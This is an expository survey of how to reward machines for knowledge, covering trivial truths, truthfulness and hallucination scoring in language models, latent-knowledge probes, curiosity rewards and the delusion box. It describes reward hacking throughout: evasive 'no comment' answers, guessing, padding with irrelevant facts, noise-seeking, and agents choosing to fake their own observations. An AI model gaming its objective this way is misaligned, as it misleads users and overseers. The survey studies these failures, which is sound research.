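In each case we prefer one set of truths to another of the same size, so we seem to want something besides truth. Philosophers have responded by changing what they count, changing how they count it, or defending the value of trivial truths.

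### Truths that interest us

Goldman's remedy is to count only truths on topics of interest, which he considers a slight revision. Alston likewise limits the aim to matters of interest or importance to us. Some critics object that such a theory no longer concerns purely epistemic value, because it depends on what else people care about. *Epistemic Value Theory and Social Epistemology* (2012) defends the restriction by arguing that a theory meant to guide real people must consider their other interests.

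The designer of a machine has to decide whose interests count. If the machine's own interests count, it can become interested in addition and collect true sums. If human interests count, the designer faces much the same problem as with weighting data by importance, and choosing good topics is not enough. Many people are interested in astronomy, but a machine with a catalogue of a billion stars could gain about 5 × 10¹⁷ truths about it by listing the distance between every two stars.

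Grimm proposes looking at questions instead of topics. Following a suggestion by Philip Kitcher, he argues that certain types of question interest us for their own sake. The most important type asks why things are one way rather than another, such as why the tide is sometimes high and sometimes low. He distinguishes the puzzlement behind such questions from curiosity about what a stranger in a café is reading, which he thinks comes from practical concerns. This explains well why nobody wants to memorise the directory, since its entries don't tell us why anything is one way rather than another.

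But we can ask why about anything. Grimm quotes Alston on this point and treats it as an advantage, because it explains why our curiosity seems to have no limit. A maximiser could therefore explain why each grain of sand on a beach lies where it does by tracing the waves that moved it. Unlike the sums, these answers would be real explanations, but the maximiser could go on collecting them forever without explaining anything that people wanted explained.

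### How much truth a sentence holds

Treanor thinks the argument from trivial truths goes wrong earlier, when it treats two true sentences as equal amounts of truth. He imagines a choice between learning the distance between two grains of sand and learning that stars form when massive clouds of molecular hydrogen collapse under gravity. Anyone who wanted to learn something would choose the fact about stars. This may simply be a preference for more truth, like preferring to learn that a man has a daughter and a son rather than only that he has a daughter.

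Grammar is a poor guide to how much a sentence contains. The sentence about sand implies that one thing is a grain of sand, that another thing is too, and that they are a certain distance apart. Counting the existence of each thing as well makes five truths. Bertrand Russell said that "Socrates is dead" combines two statements, that he was alive and that he no longer is. Treanor compares counting sentences to measuring whisky by the number of swigs it takes to empty the bottle, except that swigs vary much less in size than sentences do in content.

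This is a good objection to the philosophers' argument, which depends on finding two truths of equal size, one of which is better to know. Nobody has shown that truths about sand and stars make such a pair. Treanor does not claim to have shown that truth is the only aim. He also does not supply a measure of content, which a designer would need, and the obvious candidates work badly.

If content is measured in bits, as in Shannon's theory, stating where each of a million numbered grains of sand lies in a box one metre across, to the nearest millimetre, takes about 30 bits per grain, or 30 million bits in total. Stating how stars form takes about 20 bits if there were a million equally likely accounts, so by this measure the machine should choose the sand.

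A different measure might count the cases that a truth covers. This would favour general laws, such as the law about collapsing clouds, which covers every star that forms in this way. But it would also favour trivial truths that cover every star, such as that no star is smaller than a teacup, or that none is smaller than a teaspoon. A machine could produce such truths as easily as it could add numbers. Treanor may be right that a better measure of content would give physics the higher score, but finding that measure is most of the work of designing a knowledge objective.

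### Valuing every truth

Michael Lynch holds that believing any truth, however trivial, has some value, although other things usually matter more. Jonathan Kvanvig argues that we have a general interest in truth, which covers every particular truth, including trivial ones, unless something overrides it. On this view, we ignore truths about the dust on the desk only because our time is limited.

Grimm doubts that every truth is worth knowing. If you see a sheet of paper lying face down on a library desk, you will probably turn it over, but you won't count the specks of dust beside it. A general interest in truth can't explain the difference, because it would apply equally to both. Grimm adds that even an immortal with time for everything would find counting dust dreary. His argument relies on what bores people, so a defender of the view could reply that boredom is a poor guide to value. That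 reply makes the problem worse for anyone designing a machine's objective, because a machine that never gets bored has nothing to stop it from counting dust.

Pritchard's *Truth as a Fundamental Value* holds that truth can be a fundamental value even if some truths are worth more than others. But giving each trivial truth a small fixed value fails for the same reason as with saved bits, because a computer can produce enough of them to make up the difference. If a sum is worth a billionth as much as the theory of how stars form, a computer that does a billion additions per second matches the theory's value in one second.

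The designer could instead make each repetition worth less. If each further sum is worth half as much as the one before, all the sums together can never be worth more than twice the first. This would stop the machine from adding forever, but it would then collect other trivia, such as telephone numbers, facts about dust and the distances between stars. The designer would have to decide which truths are of the same kind, and the machine could still gain value by finding new kinds of trivia.

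Grimm mentions in a footnote Marian David's point in favour of valuing every truth. Believers usually describe God as knowing everything, and they regard this as an ideal state. A mind that held every truth would know the laws of physics as well as the facts about grains of sand, so in that case the objective would match the designer's intention. But a machine with finite memory has to leave out nearly all truths, and a plain count favours the ones that are easiest to find over those that take scientists years.

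### Truth as a standard for answers

Restricting the aim to interesting truths also leaves unexplained why we criticize badly formed beliefs about trivial matters, as Grimm points out. If you glance at your desk and guess that it holds eighteen motes of dust, your belief is badly formed even if it happens to be true. But if truths about dust have no value, and we approve of beliefs only because they serve something of value, it is unclear why the guess deserves criticism.

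Sosa avoids the problem by separating the standard for judging beliefs from the question of which topics are worth having beliefs about, which he assigns to intellectual ethics. A person can be an expert judge of shooting while hating guns. Grimm gives the example of the card game whist, in which anyone who knows that the aim is to take tricks can tell a good play from a bad one without thinking that tricks matter. Beliefs can be judged by the standard of truth in the same way, so a careless count of dust is a bad one even if the dust is not worth counting.

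Grimm objects that this does not explain why we feel bound to reconsider a belief when we learn it is unjustified. The objection is weaker for a machine, because training can push it to correct errors. Sosa's distinction suggests grading a machine on whether it gives true answers to questions someone else has chosen, with no credit for the number of truths it holds. The machine would then get no credit for listing sums nobody had asked for, but people would have to supply questions worth answering and some way to check the answers.

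## Rewarding truthful, factual and consistent answers in language models

One way to apply Sosa's distinction is to grade a machine on its answers to questions that other people have chosen, so that it cannot raise its score by listing sums. Researchers have long tested language models in much this way. But the scores they used still had trivial solutions, because a model can vary whether it answers, how many claims it makes and how certain it is.

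### Declining to comment

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested GPT-3 and other models of the time on 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. Models learn these misconceptions from their training text. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

Lin and colleagues counted an answer as truthful if it contained no false claims. A model that answered "No comment" to all 817 questions would therefore get a perfect truthfulness score. For this reason, they also scored whether each answer was informative, meaning that it reduced the uncertainty raised by the question, and reported how many answers were both truthful and informative.

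The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, and a human participant on 94%. But only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. So 37% of the model's answers (nearly two thirds of its true ones) were true but uninformative, as were 7% of the person's.

These scores are long out of date, but they show that the loophole mattered for real models. Changing GPT-3's instructions greatly affected how truthful it was but did not significantly affect how many of its answers were both true and informative. The instructions that made it more truthful must therefore have worked mostly by making it say less. Smaller models were also more truthful but less informative than larger ones. Evasion can't explain all of the difference in truthfulness, because the larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test, where they could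 not decline to answer.

Requiring answers to be informative removes the trivial solution, but it doesn't determine how much worse a wrong answer should score than no answer. Most tests of language models have given both the same score.

### Guessing when unsure

A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason why models keep stating plausible falsehoods. If a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, the expected scores are

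guess: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

"I don't know": 0

Guessing is better than admitting ignorance whenever p is above zero. Even a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being a stranger's birthday. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Suppose a model is sure of 60 answers out of 100 and has a 25% chance of being right on each of the others. If it guesses on those, it can expect 70 points, while a model with the same knowledge that abstains gets 60. The guessing model ranks higher, although it makes about 30 false statements and the other model makes none.

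The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty L for each wrong answer. The expected score for a guess is then p − L(1 − p), which is above zero only if

p > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 1, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. A penalty of 3 raises this threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 to 90%. In the example, a penalty of 1 reduces the guesser's expected score to 60 + 10 − 30 = 40, so the model that admits its ignorance now scores higher. Some school examinations have used penalties like this for years. In 2025, however, nine of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

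The first stage of training also favours guessing, because a model learns to give high probability to the kind of text people write, and people who write about birthdays usually state a date. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no false statements, but it would predict text very poorly. Kalai and colleagues prove for an idealised case that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach it to decline such questions, but scores that count only correct answers discourage this. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that some questions have no answer that anyone could find, so better models will not make the problem disappear.

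Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the argument on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 short factual questions. They added a check in which the model answered each question twice and declined to answer if its two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, the check reduced correct answers from 49% to 42% and wrong answers, calculated from the published scores, from about 44% to 14%. Most users would probably prefer the model with the check, but it would score lower in a ranking by correct answers alone. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the check raises GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. The other three models showed the same pattern.

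The right penalty for an error depends on the use, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a wrong weight limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when the penalty is zero and decline to answer when it is high. In their test, the version with the check scored higher at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is less impressive because the check there picked the better of the two answers instead of declining to answer.

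The models declined more often when told of a higher penalty, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that declined every question would have beaten them with a score of zero. This is the "no comment" solution again, although it does not maximize the score here, because a model that answered only the questions it was very likely to get right would score higher. The penalty is a good fix for the scoring, but the experiment only compared ways of using existing models, so it did not test whether developers can train models to respond to the penalty properly. Outside tests, people also rarely tell a model how sure it should be before answering.

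### Padding answers with correct facts

Many questions call for answers of several paragraphs, in which a model also chooses which claims to make. Researchers often score such answers by factual precision, the number of correct claims divided by the total number of claims. One program for this, VeriScore, uses a language model to split an answer into claims and check each one against web search results.

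Rewarding precision encourages a model to leave out claims that are less likely to be right. Suppose a model could make 10 claims about a person with a 99% chance of being right on each, and 40 more with an 80% chance on each. Its expected precision is about 84% if it makes all 50 claims and 99% if it makes only the 10 safest. The safest claims are often ones the reader already knows.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, wanted to use precision as a training reward, which a model can satisfy by saying little. Rewarding the number of correct claims as well would make answers longer, but a model could then recite the same accurate encyclopaedia article in reply to every question. They saw a milder case in an early experiment. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model said that he was an immigration lawyer and that it had no details of his work, then stated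 many correct facts about immigration law. Training had produced behaviour similar to that of the people philosophers had imagined collecting trivial truths.

Their final formula has three parts:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

F is the number of correct claims and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if a second language model prefers the answer to one written by the original, untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The designer sets the weights λ and μ. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

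Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with different versions of this reward and averaged the results over six sets of questions. A stronger model, GPT-4o, judged how often the trained model's answers were better than the original's.

| Reward used in training | Precision | Correct claims per answer | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
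| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Training for precision alone made answers more accurate but worse overall. Surprisingly, it didn't make them less detailed. The "+ 1" in the formula may be part of the reason. Chen and colleagues added it to avoid dividing by zero, but it also removes much of the reward for very short answers. A single correct claim earns only 0.5, while ten earn 0.91 and fifty earn 0.98.

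Adding the reward for detail raised precision to the highest figure in the table, so the model would have ranked first on factual accuracy alone. The number of correct claims also rose, to 38.3, but the share of comparisons won fell to 36.9%. Chen and colleagues examined the answers and found general statements that were true but had little to do with the question.

The relevance term largely solved the problem, as long as the weight on detail stayed small. The padding came back when both weights were 0.1. At those weights, multiplying the number of correct claims by about 2.7 adds as much reward as winning the comparison, assuming the log is natural. For their main model, Chen and colleagues dropped the reward for detail by setting its weight, λ, to zero.

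This is real progress on accuracy, since precision rose by 23 points and the judge did not find the answers less helpful. The evidence about helpfulness is weaker, because winning 54.4% of comparisons is a modest lead and language models did all the judging. Having people check long answers would have cost too much. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar fix, which adds a reward from a model trained on human preferences and a penalty for long or redundant answers. In both cases the developers had to add a measure of what readers want from an answer, because counting correct claims does not measure that.

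### Looking for consistent beliefs inside a model

All these scores need someone or something to check the answers, which is difficult when a model knows more than the people judging it. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a model may then learn to give answers that people would judge true instead of reporting what it believes.

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed Contrast-Consistent Search, a method that works without labelled answers. It relies on the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. They hoped that, apart from a model's knowledge of what is true, few things represented inside it would obey this rule.

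The method takes a yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, and makes two texts from it, one ending in "yes" and one in "no". The language model reads both, and the method records its activations, the numbers that the network computes internally while reading. It then subtracts the average for all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and does the same for the "no" texts, so that the last word itself is less of a giveaway. Finally, a small formula called a probe turns each set of activations into a probability. Let p be the probability that the "yes" text is true and q the probability that the "no" text is true. Training adjusts the probe, and leaves the language model alone, to make a loss as small as possible. The loss starts with

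consistency term = (p − (1 − q))²

On its own, this term has a trivial solution, which Burns and colleagues themselves call degenerate. If the probe gives 0.5 to every text, then p − (1 − q) = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the loss is perfect although the probe has told us nothing. They therefore added

confidence term = (the smaller of p and q)²

With the confidence term added, a probe that answers 0.5 to everything has a loss of 0.25 per question. The confidence term would not work alone either, because a probe could minimize it by giving both texts a probability of 0, which calls everything false. The consistency term adds a loss of 1 for that. The total loss is zero only when the probe gives one text a probability of 1 and the other 0.

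On average over ten sets of questions and five models, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for a bias towards one reply. A probe trained with the correct answers reached 83.7%. In another test, the researchers tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before each new one. One model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% correct, while the method's accuracy on that model stayed above 80%.

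Swapping p and q for every question reverses all of a probe's answers but doesn't change its loss, so a probe that is always wrong can have the same loss as one that is always right. Burns and colleagues reported whichever of the two sets of answers was more accurate, and suggested a way to choose between them without an answer key.

### Arbitrary answers that are just as consistent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the same thing can happen question by question. A probe can give p = 1 and q = 0 if a question has some arbitrary property, such as an even number of letters, and p = 0 and q = 1 if it doesn't. The two probabilities add up to one and the smaller is zero, so the repaired loss is zero. Each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign answers to 1,000 questions gives zero loss in this way. They also proved, for a slightly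 corrected version of the loss, that any probe can be changed to give any answers without affecting its loss.

These proofs show only that such probes are possible. Burns and colleagues used simple probes, which may be unable to represent most of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ assignments. Training might also happen to favour the truth. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested which property the method finds in practice.

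One experiment used film reviews that the method had previously sorted well into positive and negative. Half the reviews, chosen at random, had the word "Banana" added to the end, and the other half had "Shed". Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, no better than chance. The probe's result depends on its random starting values, and in many runs it sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word instead.

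A more realistic experiment added the opinion of a character called Alice, which was randomly positive or negative for each review. The probes' answers matched Alice's opinions. This result can be interpreted in more than one way, because the text also said that Alice was an expert whom everyone copied. Farquhar and colleagues add that the probe may only have detected whether the last word of the text matched Alice's word. In a third experiment, Alice answered examples correctly except when they were about companies, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, where Alice had not yet given an opinion, almost half the probes gave the wrong answers she would have given.

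They also compared the method with principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction in which data vary most and ignores consistency. The two gave much the same answers. The original success therefore seems to have come mainly from comparing "yes" and "no" texts, in cases where truth happened to be the most prominent remaining difference, with little contribution from the consistency rule.

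A defender could add more rules, for example that "A and B" is never more probable than A. This would exclude the property of having an even number of letters, but probably not the beliefs of other people. A model that predicts text from the internet needs to represent what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and Farquhar and colleagues expect many of these sets of beliefs to be consistent too. A year earlier, Burns had argued that there would be only a few such sets, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own. That would work if there were only a few, but nobody has shown this to be the case.

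Later work has tried to repair the method. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar texts before subtracting averages, in order to remove distracting features. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) instead searches for a set of true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. Giving every example the same label would make the labels easy to predict, so a second condition, logical consistency, is again needed to rule out a trivial solution. This approach does no better than guessing when the desired property is not already prominent in the model. The paper shows this with an extreme case, in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun.

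Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of these methods on two versions of Llama 3.1 and found none that worked reliably. When they marked one of two solutions to a school maths problem as the one a character agreed with, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Changing the tense of a solution usually lowered accuracy by less than two points. In another test, the methods had to judge whether politicians' statements were factually correct, but nearly all of them sorted the statements by political leaning instead. Grouping texts as in the cluster method did not change their conclusions.

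The methods were also overconfident. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions that are neither true nor false, and the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the maths. In Contrast-Consistent Search, the confidence term explains this, because it penalises doubt on every question, including those with no right answer. This encourages guessing, as does a test that gives no credit for "I don't know". The term can't be the whole explanation, since methods without it were overconfident too.

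A small number of human labels sometimes helped. Canavan and colleagues trained one probe on easy questions with known answers and used it to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. With the larger model, the probe ranked a safe sequence of commands above a malicious one 87% of the time, better than any method trained on unlabelled commands that were all or nearly all safe. With the smaller model, the figure was only 67%. In real use, nobody would have the correct answers needed to check how well the probe was working.

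## Rewarding surprise and information gain

Grading a model's answers requires worthwhile questions and someone who can check the answers. An agent exploring an unfamiliar place by itself has neither, so researchers have also tried rewarding learning itself. The agent predicts what it will observe next, and its reward depends on either how wrong the prediction was or how much the observation changed its beliefs.

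### The noisy television

The simplest reward of this kind is the size of the agent's error:

reward = distance between the predicted observation and the actual one

Schmidhuber's earliest curious agents received a reward for surprise, measured by the error in their predictions. This reward works well where the agent can learn everything, because the agent soon predicts familiar places accurately, earns little there and moves on. The reward fails when the agent finds a television showing static. Its predictions of the static never improve, so it keeps earning reward by watching and has no reason to leave.

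In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments, most of them video games, with prediction error as the only reward. The agents still scored well in many of the games. Losing a life usually sends the player back to the opening scene, which the agent can already predict, so staying alive brought more surprise. The researchers then put a television in a simulated maze and let the agents change the channel, which greatly slowed their progress towards the goal of the maze.

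The good scores depend as much on how video games are designed as on curiosity. Designers fill games with new things that a player can learn, and they rarely include an endless source of static.

### Subtracting the noise

A better reward would leave out the part of the error that no amount of data can remove. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) try to estimate that part and subtract it.

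They start from the total improvement in the agent's predictions of everything it has seen. Suppose the agent's error at some spot is 7 on its first visit and will be 1 when training ends. However the error moves in between, the separate improvements add up to 6, because every intermediate value enters the sum once with a plus and once with a minus. The agent can therefore receive the credit for a visit immediately, as its present error minus the error that will remain at the end. (This is exact if later rewards count as much as earlier ones.)

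Nobody knows the remaining error in advance, so a second network, called the critic, estimates it. After each observation, the network that makes the predictions updates itself, and the critic learns to predict how much error is left. The agent then receives

reward = current error − critic's estimate of the remaining error

When the agent faces static, the prediction error and the critic's estimate of it are about equal, so the reward is close to zero. If the critic's estimate is too low, the agent keeps returning to the static, and each return gives the critic more data to correct the estimate. The critic also has an easier task than the predicting network, since it only has to learn how hard a place is to predict, not what it looks like.

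Bhaskara and Wang tested the method on a 30-by-30 grid. In one half, each cell always displayed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In the other half, each cell displayed a new random pattern at every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured the average error on the fixed patterns. They repeated the experiment five times with each reward.

| What the agent's reward depended on | Final error on the fixed patterns |
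|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| How rarely it had visited a cell | 5.59 |
| Improvement after one training step | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 |
| How unfamiliar its position seemed to a network | 2.22 |
| Error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |

An agent that predicted half-grey for every pixel would have an error of √(200 × 0.25), or about 7.07. The agent rewarded for prediction error ended with an error of 7.11, so it learned essentially nothing about the learnable half of the grid in 35,000 steps.

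Rewarding the improvement after a single training step, which Schmidhuber had suggested in 1991, helped a great deal but did worse than moving at random. One step gives a very noisy estimate of what the agent can eventually learn. Random movement does well here because the grid has no obstacles, so a wandering agent soon drifts into the learnable half. With the critic, the agent spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in that half, compared with 43% for random movement and 95% for the agent that knew the true noise level. The critic's estimate for the random cells came within 5% of the correct value after 400 steps.

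The method convincingly solves the problem of static in a world designed to contain only static and fixed patterns, but Bhaskara and Wang have yet to test it in richer environments. The fixed patterns are also meaningless, so an agent that memorised all of them would know nothing anyone wanted to know. The method separates what the agent can learn from what it can't, but doesn't determine whether the learnable part is worth learning.

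In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) tested a related method in more demanding settings, including a three-dimensional maze seen through a camera and several Atari games. Their agent also has a second network that predicts errors, but this one estimates how large the error would have been before the latest round of training. The reward is that estimate minus the current error, both on a logarithmic scale. When noise was present, the agent visited more of the maze and scored higher in the games than agents trained with the comparison methods.

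Hou and colleagues also connect their reward to information gain, which measures how far an observation shifts an agent's beliefs about which hypothesis is true. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, they prove that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and that it is zero exactly when the agent has learned nothing. The estimate of past error has to be an average, because comparing the agent with a single earlier model could make the reward negative even when the agent had learned something. The proof gives only a lower bound, so it doesn't show that an observation with twice the reward taught the agent more.

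### The dark room

Minimising surprise causes the opposite failure. The surprise of an observation is log₂(1/P), where P is the probability the agent assigned to it beforehand. An agent that minimised surprise could find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing there would contradict its predictions.

Neuroscientists call this the dark-room problem, and it became a standard objection to Karl Friston's free-energy principle, which holds that living things act to keep their long-run surprise low. (Free energy is never smaller than surprise and is easier for a brain to compute.) Critics asked why animals explore and play if the principle is true.

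Friston and other defenders of the principle reply that surprise depends on what the animal expects. Evolution has shaped a mouse's body and brain to "expect" food, warmth and movement, so hours of hunger in the dark are highly surprising to it. Suppose the mouse expects an hour in which nothing happens with a probability of 1%, and each of several kinds of eventful hour with a probability of 1 in 16. The empty hour then has a surprise of 6.6 bits and an eventful one only 4 bits, so the mouse should leave the room.

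This reply preserves the principle as an account of animals, but it requires some of their expectations to resist evidence. A mouse that learned from experience that one dark hour follows another might come to give the next one a probability of 99%. Its surprise would then fall to about 0.01 bits, and it would stop avoiding the dark. Expectations that resist evidence in this way function as goals, so they explain most of what the mouse seeks, rather than the minimising of surprise. Evolution has not given machines any such expectations. A designer who wanted a machine to do science would have to build in an expectation of making discoveries, and would first need to define a discovery.

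Later versions of the theory also favor actions likely to resolve uncertainty, which brings them closer to rewarding information gain. In his interview with MIRI, Orseau warned against a similar confusion, which is to equate seeking knowledge with learning to predict every possible future. An agent with that goal could jump into a trap where all observations are the same whatever it does, because its predictions would then be perfect. Orseau's own agents assign no value to jumping into the trap.

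### Seeking entropy and seeking information

Orseau's agents are theoretical ideals in the tradition of AIXI. A knowledge-seeking agent of this kind considers a large set of possible environments and gives each environment ν a probability w(ν). The environment ν in turn gives each possible observation e a probability ν(e). The agent's overall prediction ξ(e) is the average of these, weighted by its beliefs. Orseau proposed one value function in 2011, and with Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter another in 2013. For a single step they are

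entropy-seeking value = Σₑ ξ(e) · log₂(1/ξ(e))

information-seeking value = Σᵥ w(ν) Σₑ ν(e) · log₂(ν(e)/ξ(e))

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) presents the full versions together. Both sum over whole sequences of observations up to some future time. The entropy-seeking agent looks for observations it can't predict, while the information-seeking agent looks for observations whose probability differs between environments, since only these can change its beliefs.

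Expanding the logarithm shows exactly how the two differ:

entropy-seeking value = information-seeking value + average noise

The average noise is the entropy that would remain even if the agent knew which environment it was in.

Suppose the agent can either watch a screen that shows one of 1,024 pictures at random or open a box that holds a red or blue ball. It already knows how the screen works and thinks the two colours are equally likely. The screen offers 10 bits of entropy but no information, while the box offers 1 bit of each. The information-seeking agent therefore opens the box, while the entropy-seeking agent watches the screen at this step and every later one.

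Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that in a world without chance, the noise term is zero and the two agents behave alike. Orseau designed the earlier agent for such worlds, and he told MIRI that in a noisy world it might stare at a detuned television forever.

### An example with missing probability

Leike and Hutter give a small example of another way the entropy formula can go wrong. Some of the programs an ideal agent considers stop without producing any more output, so the probabilities of its next observations may add up to less than one.

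The example has two equally likely environments and two actions. Action α produces an observation 10% of the time, and otherwise the environment ends. The observation is 0 in one environment and 1 in the other, so the agent can learn from it which environment it is in. In both environments, action β produces a 0 half the time and otherwise the environment ends, so the agent can't learn anything from it about which environment it is in.

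For α, the agent's overall probability is 0.05 for a 0 and 0.05 for a 1. The entropy formula gives

value of α = 2 × 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 0.432

value of β = 0.5 × log₂(1/0.5) = 0.5

The agent prefers β, the useless action. The formula has counted the chance of getting nothing as if it were something to learn.

Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to one removes the error. Each of α's two outcomes then has a probability of one half, so α is worth 1 bit, and β's only outcome becomes certain, so β is worth 0 bits. Leike and Hutter include this rescaling in their definition of the entropy-seeking agent. Rescaling does not solve the television problem, because the probabilities of the television's pictures already add up to one.

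### What researchers have proved

As both agents gain experience in any world that a program could produce without using chance, the value they achieve by their own standards converges on the best possible. Orseau proved this for the entropy-seeking agent in 2011, given suitable limits on how far ahead it plans.

The information-seeking agent has the stronger results. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, showed that it doesn't treat noise as information, even when its hypotheses include every computable stochastic environment. It also avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps, and it learns to predict the consequences of actions it never takes. Ordinary learning agents generally fail to do the latter. An agent that seeks reward may settle into a routine and never learn what other actions would have led to.

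Leike and Hutter prove that a program can approximate nearly optimal versions of both agents, meaning that its answers eventually stop changing, but nobody can tell when they have.

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, built simplified versions of these agents and ran them in grid mazes. One tile was a dispenser that gave a reward at random, typically three times in four. In one set-up, the agents knew everything except where the dispenser was. The entropy-seeking agents found it and stayed, because its rewards were the only thing they still couldn't predict. At that rate, each outcome carries about 0.81 bits of entropy, however long the agent has been watching. The information-seeking agent had nothing more to learn once it had found the dispenser, so it wandered at random.

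In the other set-up, the agents also had to learn the layout of the maze and how often each tile gave a reward. The information-seeking agent now walked past the dispenser and kept exploring. In one run it had discovered more than 90% of the maze by step 440, and it explored considerably more of the maze than the entropy-seeking agents did. It used the same formula in both set-ups, but its behaviour changed from aimless wandering to systematic exploration because its designers had given it a different set of hypotheses.

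### The delusion box

A delusion box lets an agent program its own observations, which gives it a more direct way to avoid surprise or collect reward. Ring and Orseau give short calculations to support their claims about which agents would use the box.

Take an agent that seeks reward, with 1 as the highest reward possible. Let P be the probability it gives to having a delusion box, and let r be the average reward it expects if it has one and leaves it alone. By setting the box to show the maximum, it can expect at least P. By leaving the box alone, it can expect at most P × r + (1 − P), even on the generous assumption that every world without a box pays the maximum. The box is the better choice once

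P > 1/(2 − r)

If honest work brings an average reward of 0.5, the agent switches to the box when it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. If honest work brings 0.9, the agent has to be about 91% sure. Either way, an agent that has a box can explore until it is sure enough to switch.

The prediction-seeking agent scores a point for every correct prediction, so it does best by ending its mistakes as soon as it can. Each mistake rules out at least half of the possibilities the agent still considers, weighted by their probability. Suppose that all the worlds containing a box initially have a combined probability of 1 in 1,000, and that the actual world has a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ because it is so complicated. The agent then needs only about 10 mistakes to learn that it has a box, while learning how the world behaves could take about 1,000. It has no reason to make the other 990, because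 it can have the box display something simple from then on, in effect building its own dark room.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains by ruling out possible worlds, so with the same numbers it does better to leave the box alone. The total probability of the worlds it hasn't ruled out can't fall below 1 in 1,000 while it watches its own display, but can fall towards 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ if it looks at the outside world. Ring and Orseau suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence.

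Their argument concerns the 2011 agent and a box that runs an ordinary program. A real agent could point its camera at a detuned television and take the static as ruling out one possible world after another. Orseau conceded to MIRI that this could well be called self-delusion. The information-seeking agent should avoid this too, since it gives noise no value.

### Hibbard's reservations

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments about the three agents that use the box look formal but are not complete proofs. The same is true of their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent. Hibbard's main reservation is that knowledge-seeking agents have very specialised goals. Most people who build an agent want it to do something other than learn, so the knowledge-seeking agent's resistance to the box doesn't help them much.

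Hibbard proposes calculating an agent's utility from its model of the world instead of from its observations. For example, he can't see or hear his dogs, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about how they are, not about what he sees. An agent with this kind of goal gains nothing from a false picture of contented dogs, because it knows the picture is false. Hibbard demonstrates the idea with two simple agents but gives no general proof. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) adds that the agent's model has to be accurate, although an agent with a bad model has more immediate problems, like a person who may shoot himself because he mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

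Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, find Hibbard's argument convincing but see a serious drawback in requiring the designer to write the utility function by hand, in terms of the agent's internal picture of the world. If that picture is a neural network, the designer may be unable to read it. This drawback is especially serious if the agent is meant to do science. A designer can describe familiar objects like dogs and kitchens in advance, but a good theory of something nobody yet understands is much harder to specify, because its concepts may not exist when the designer writes the goal.

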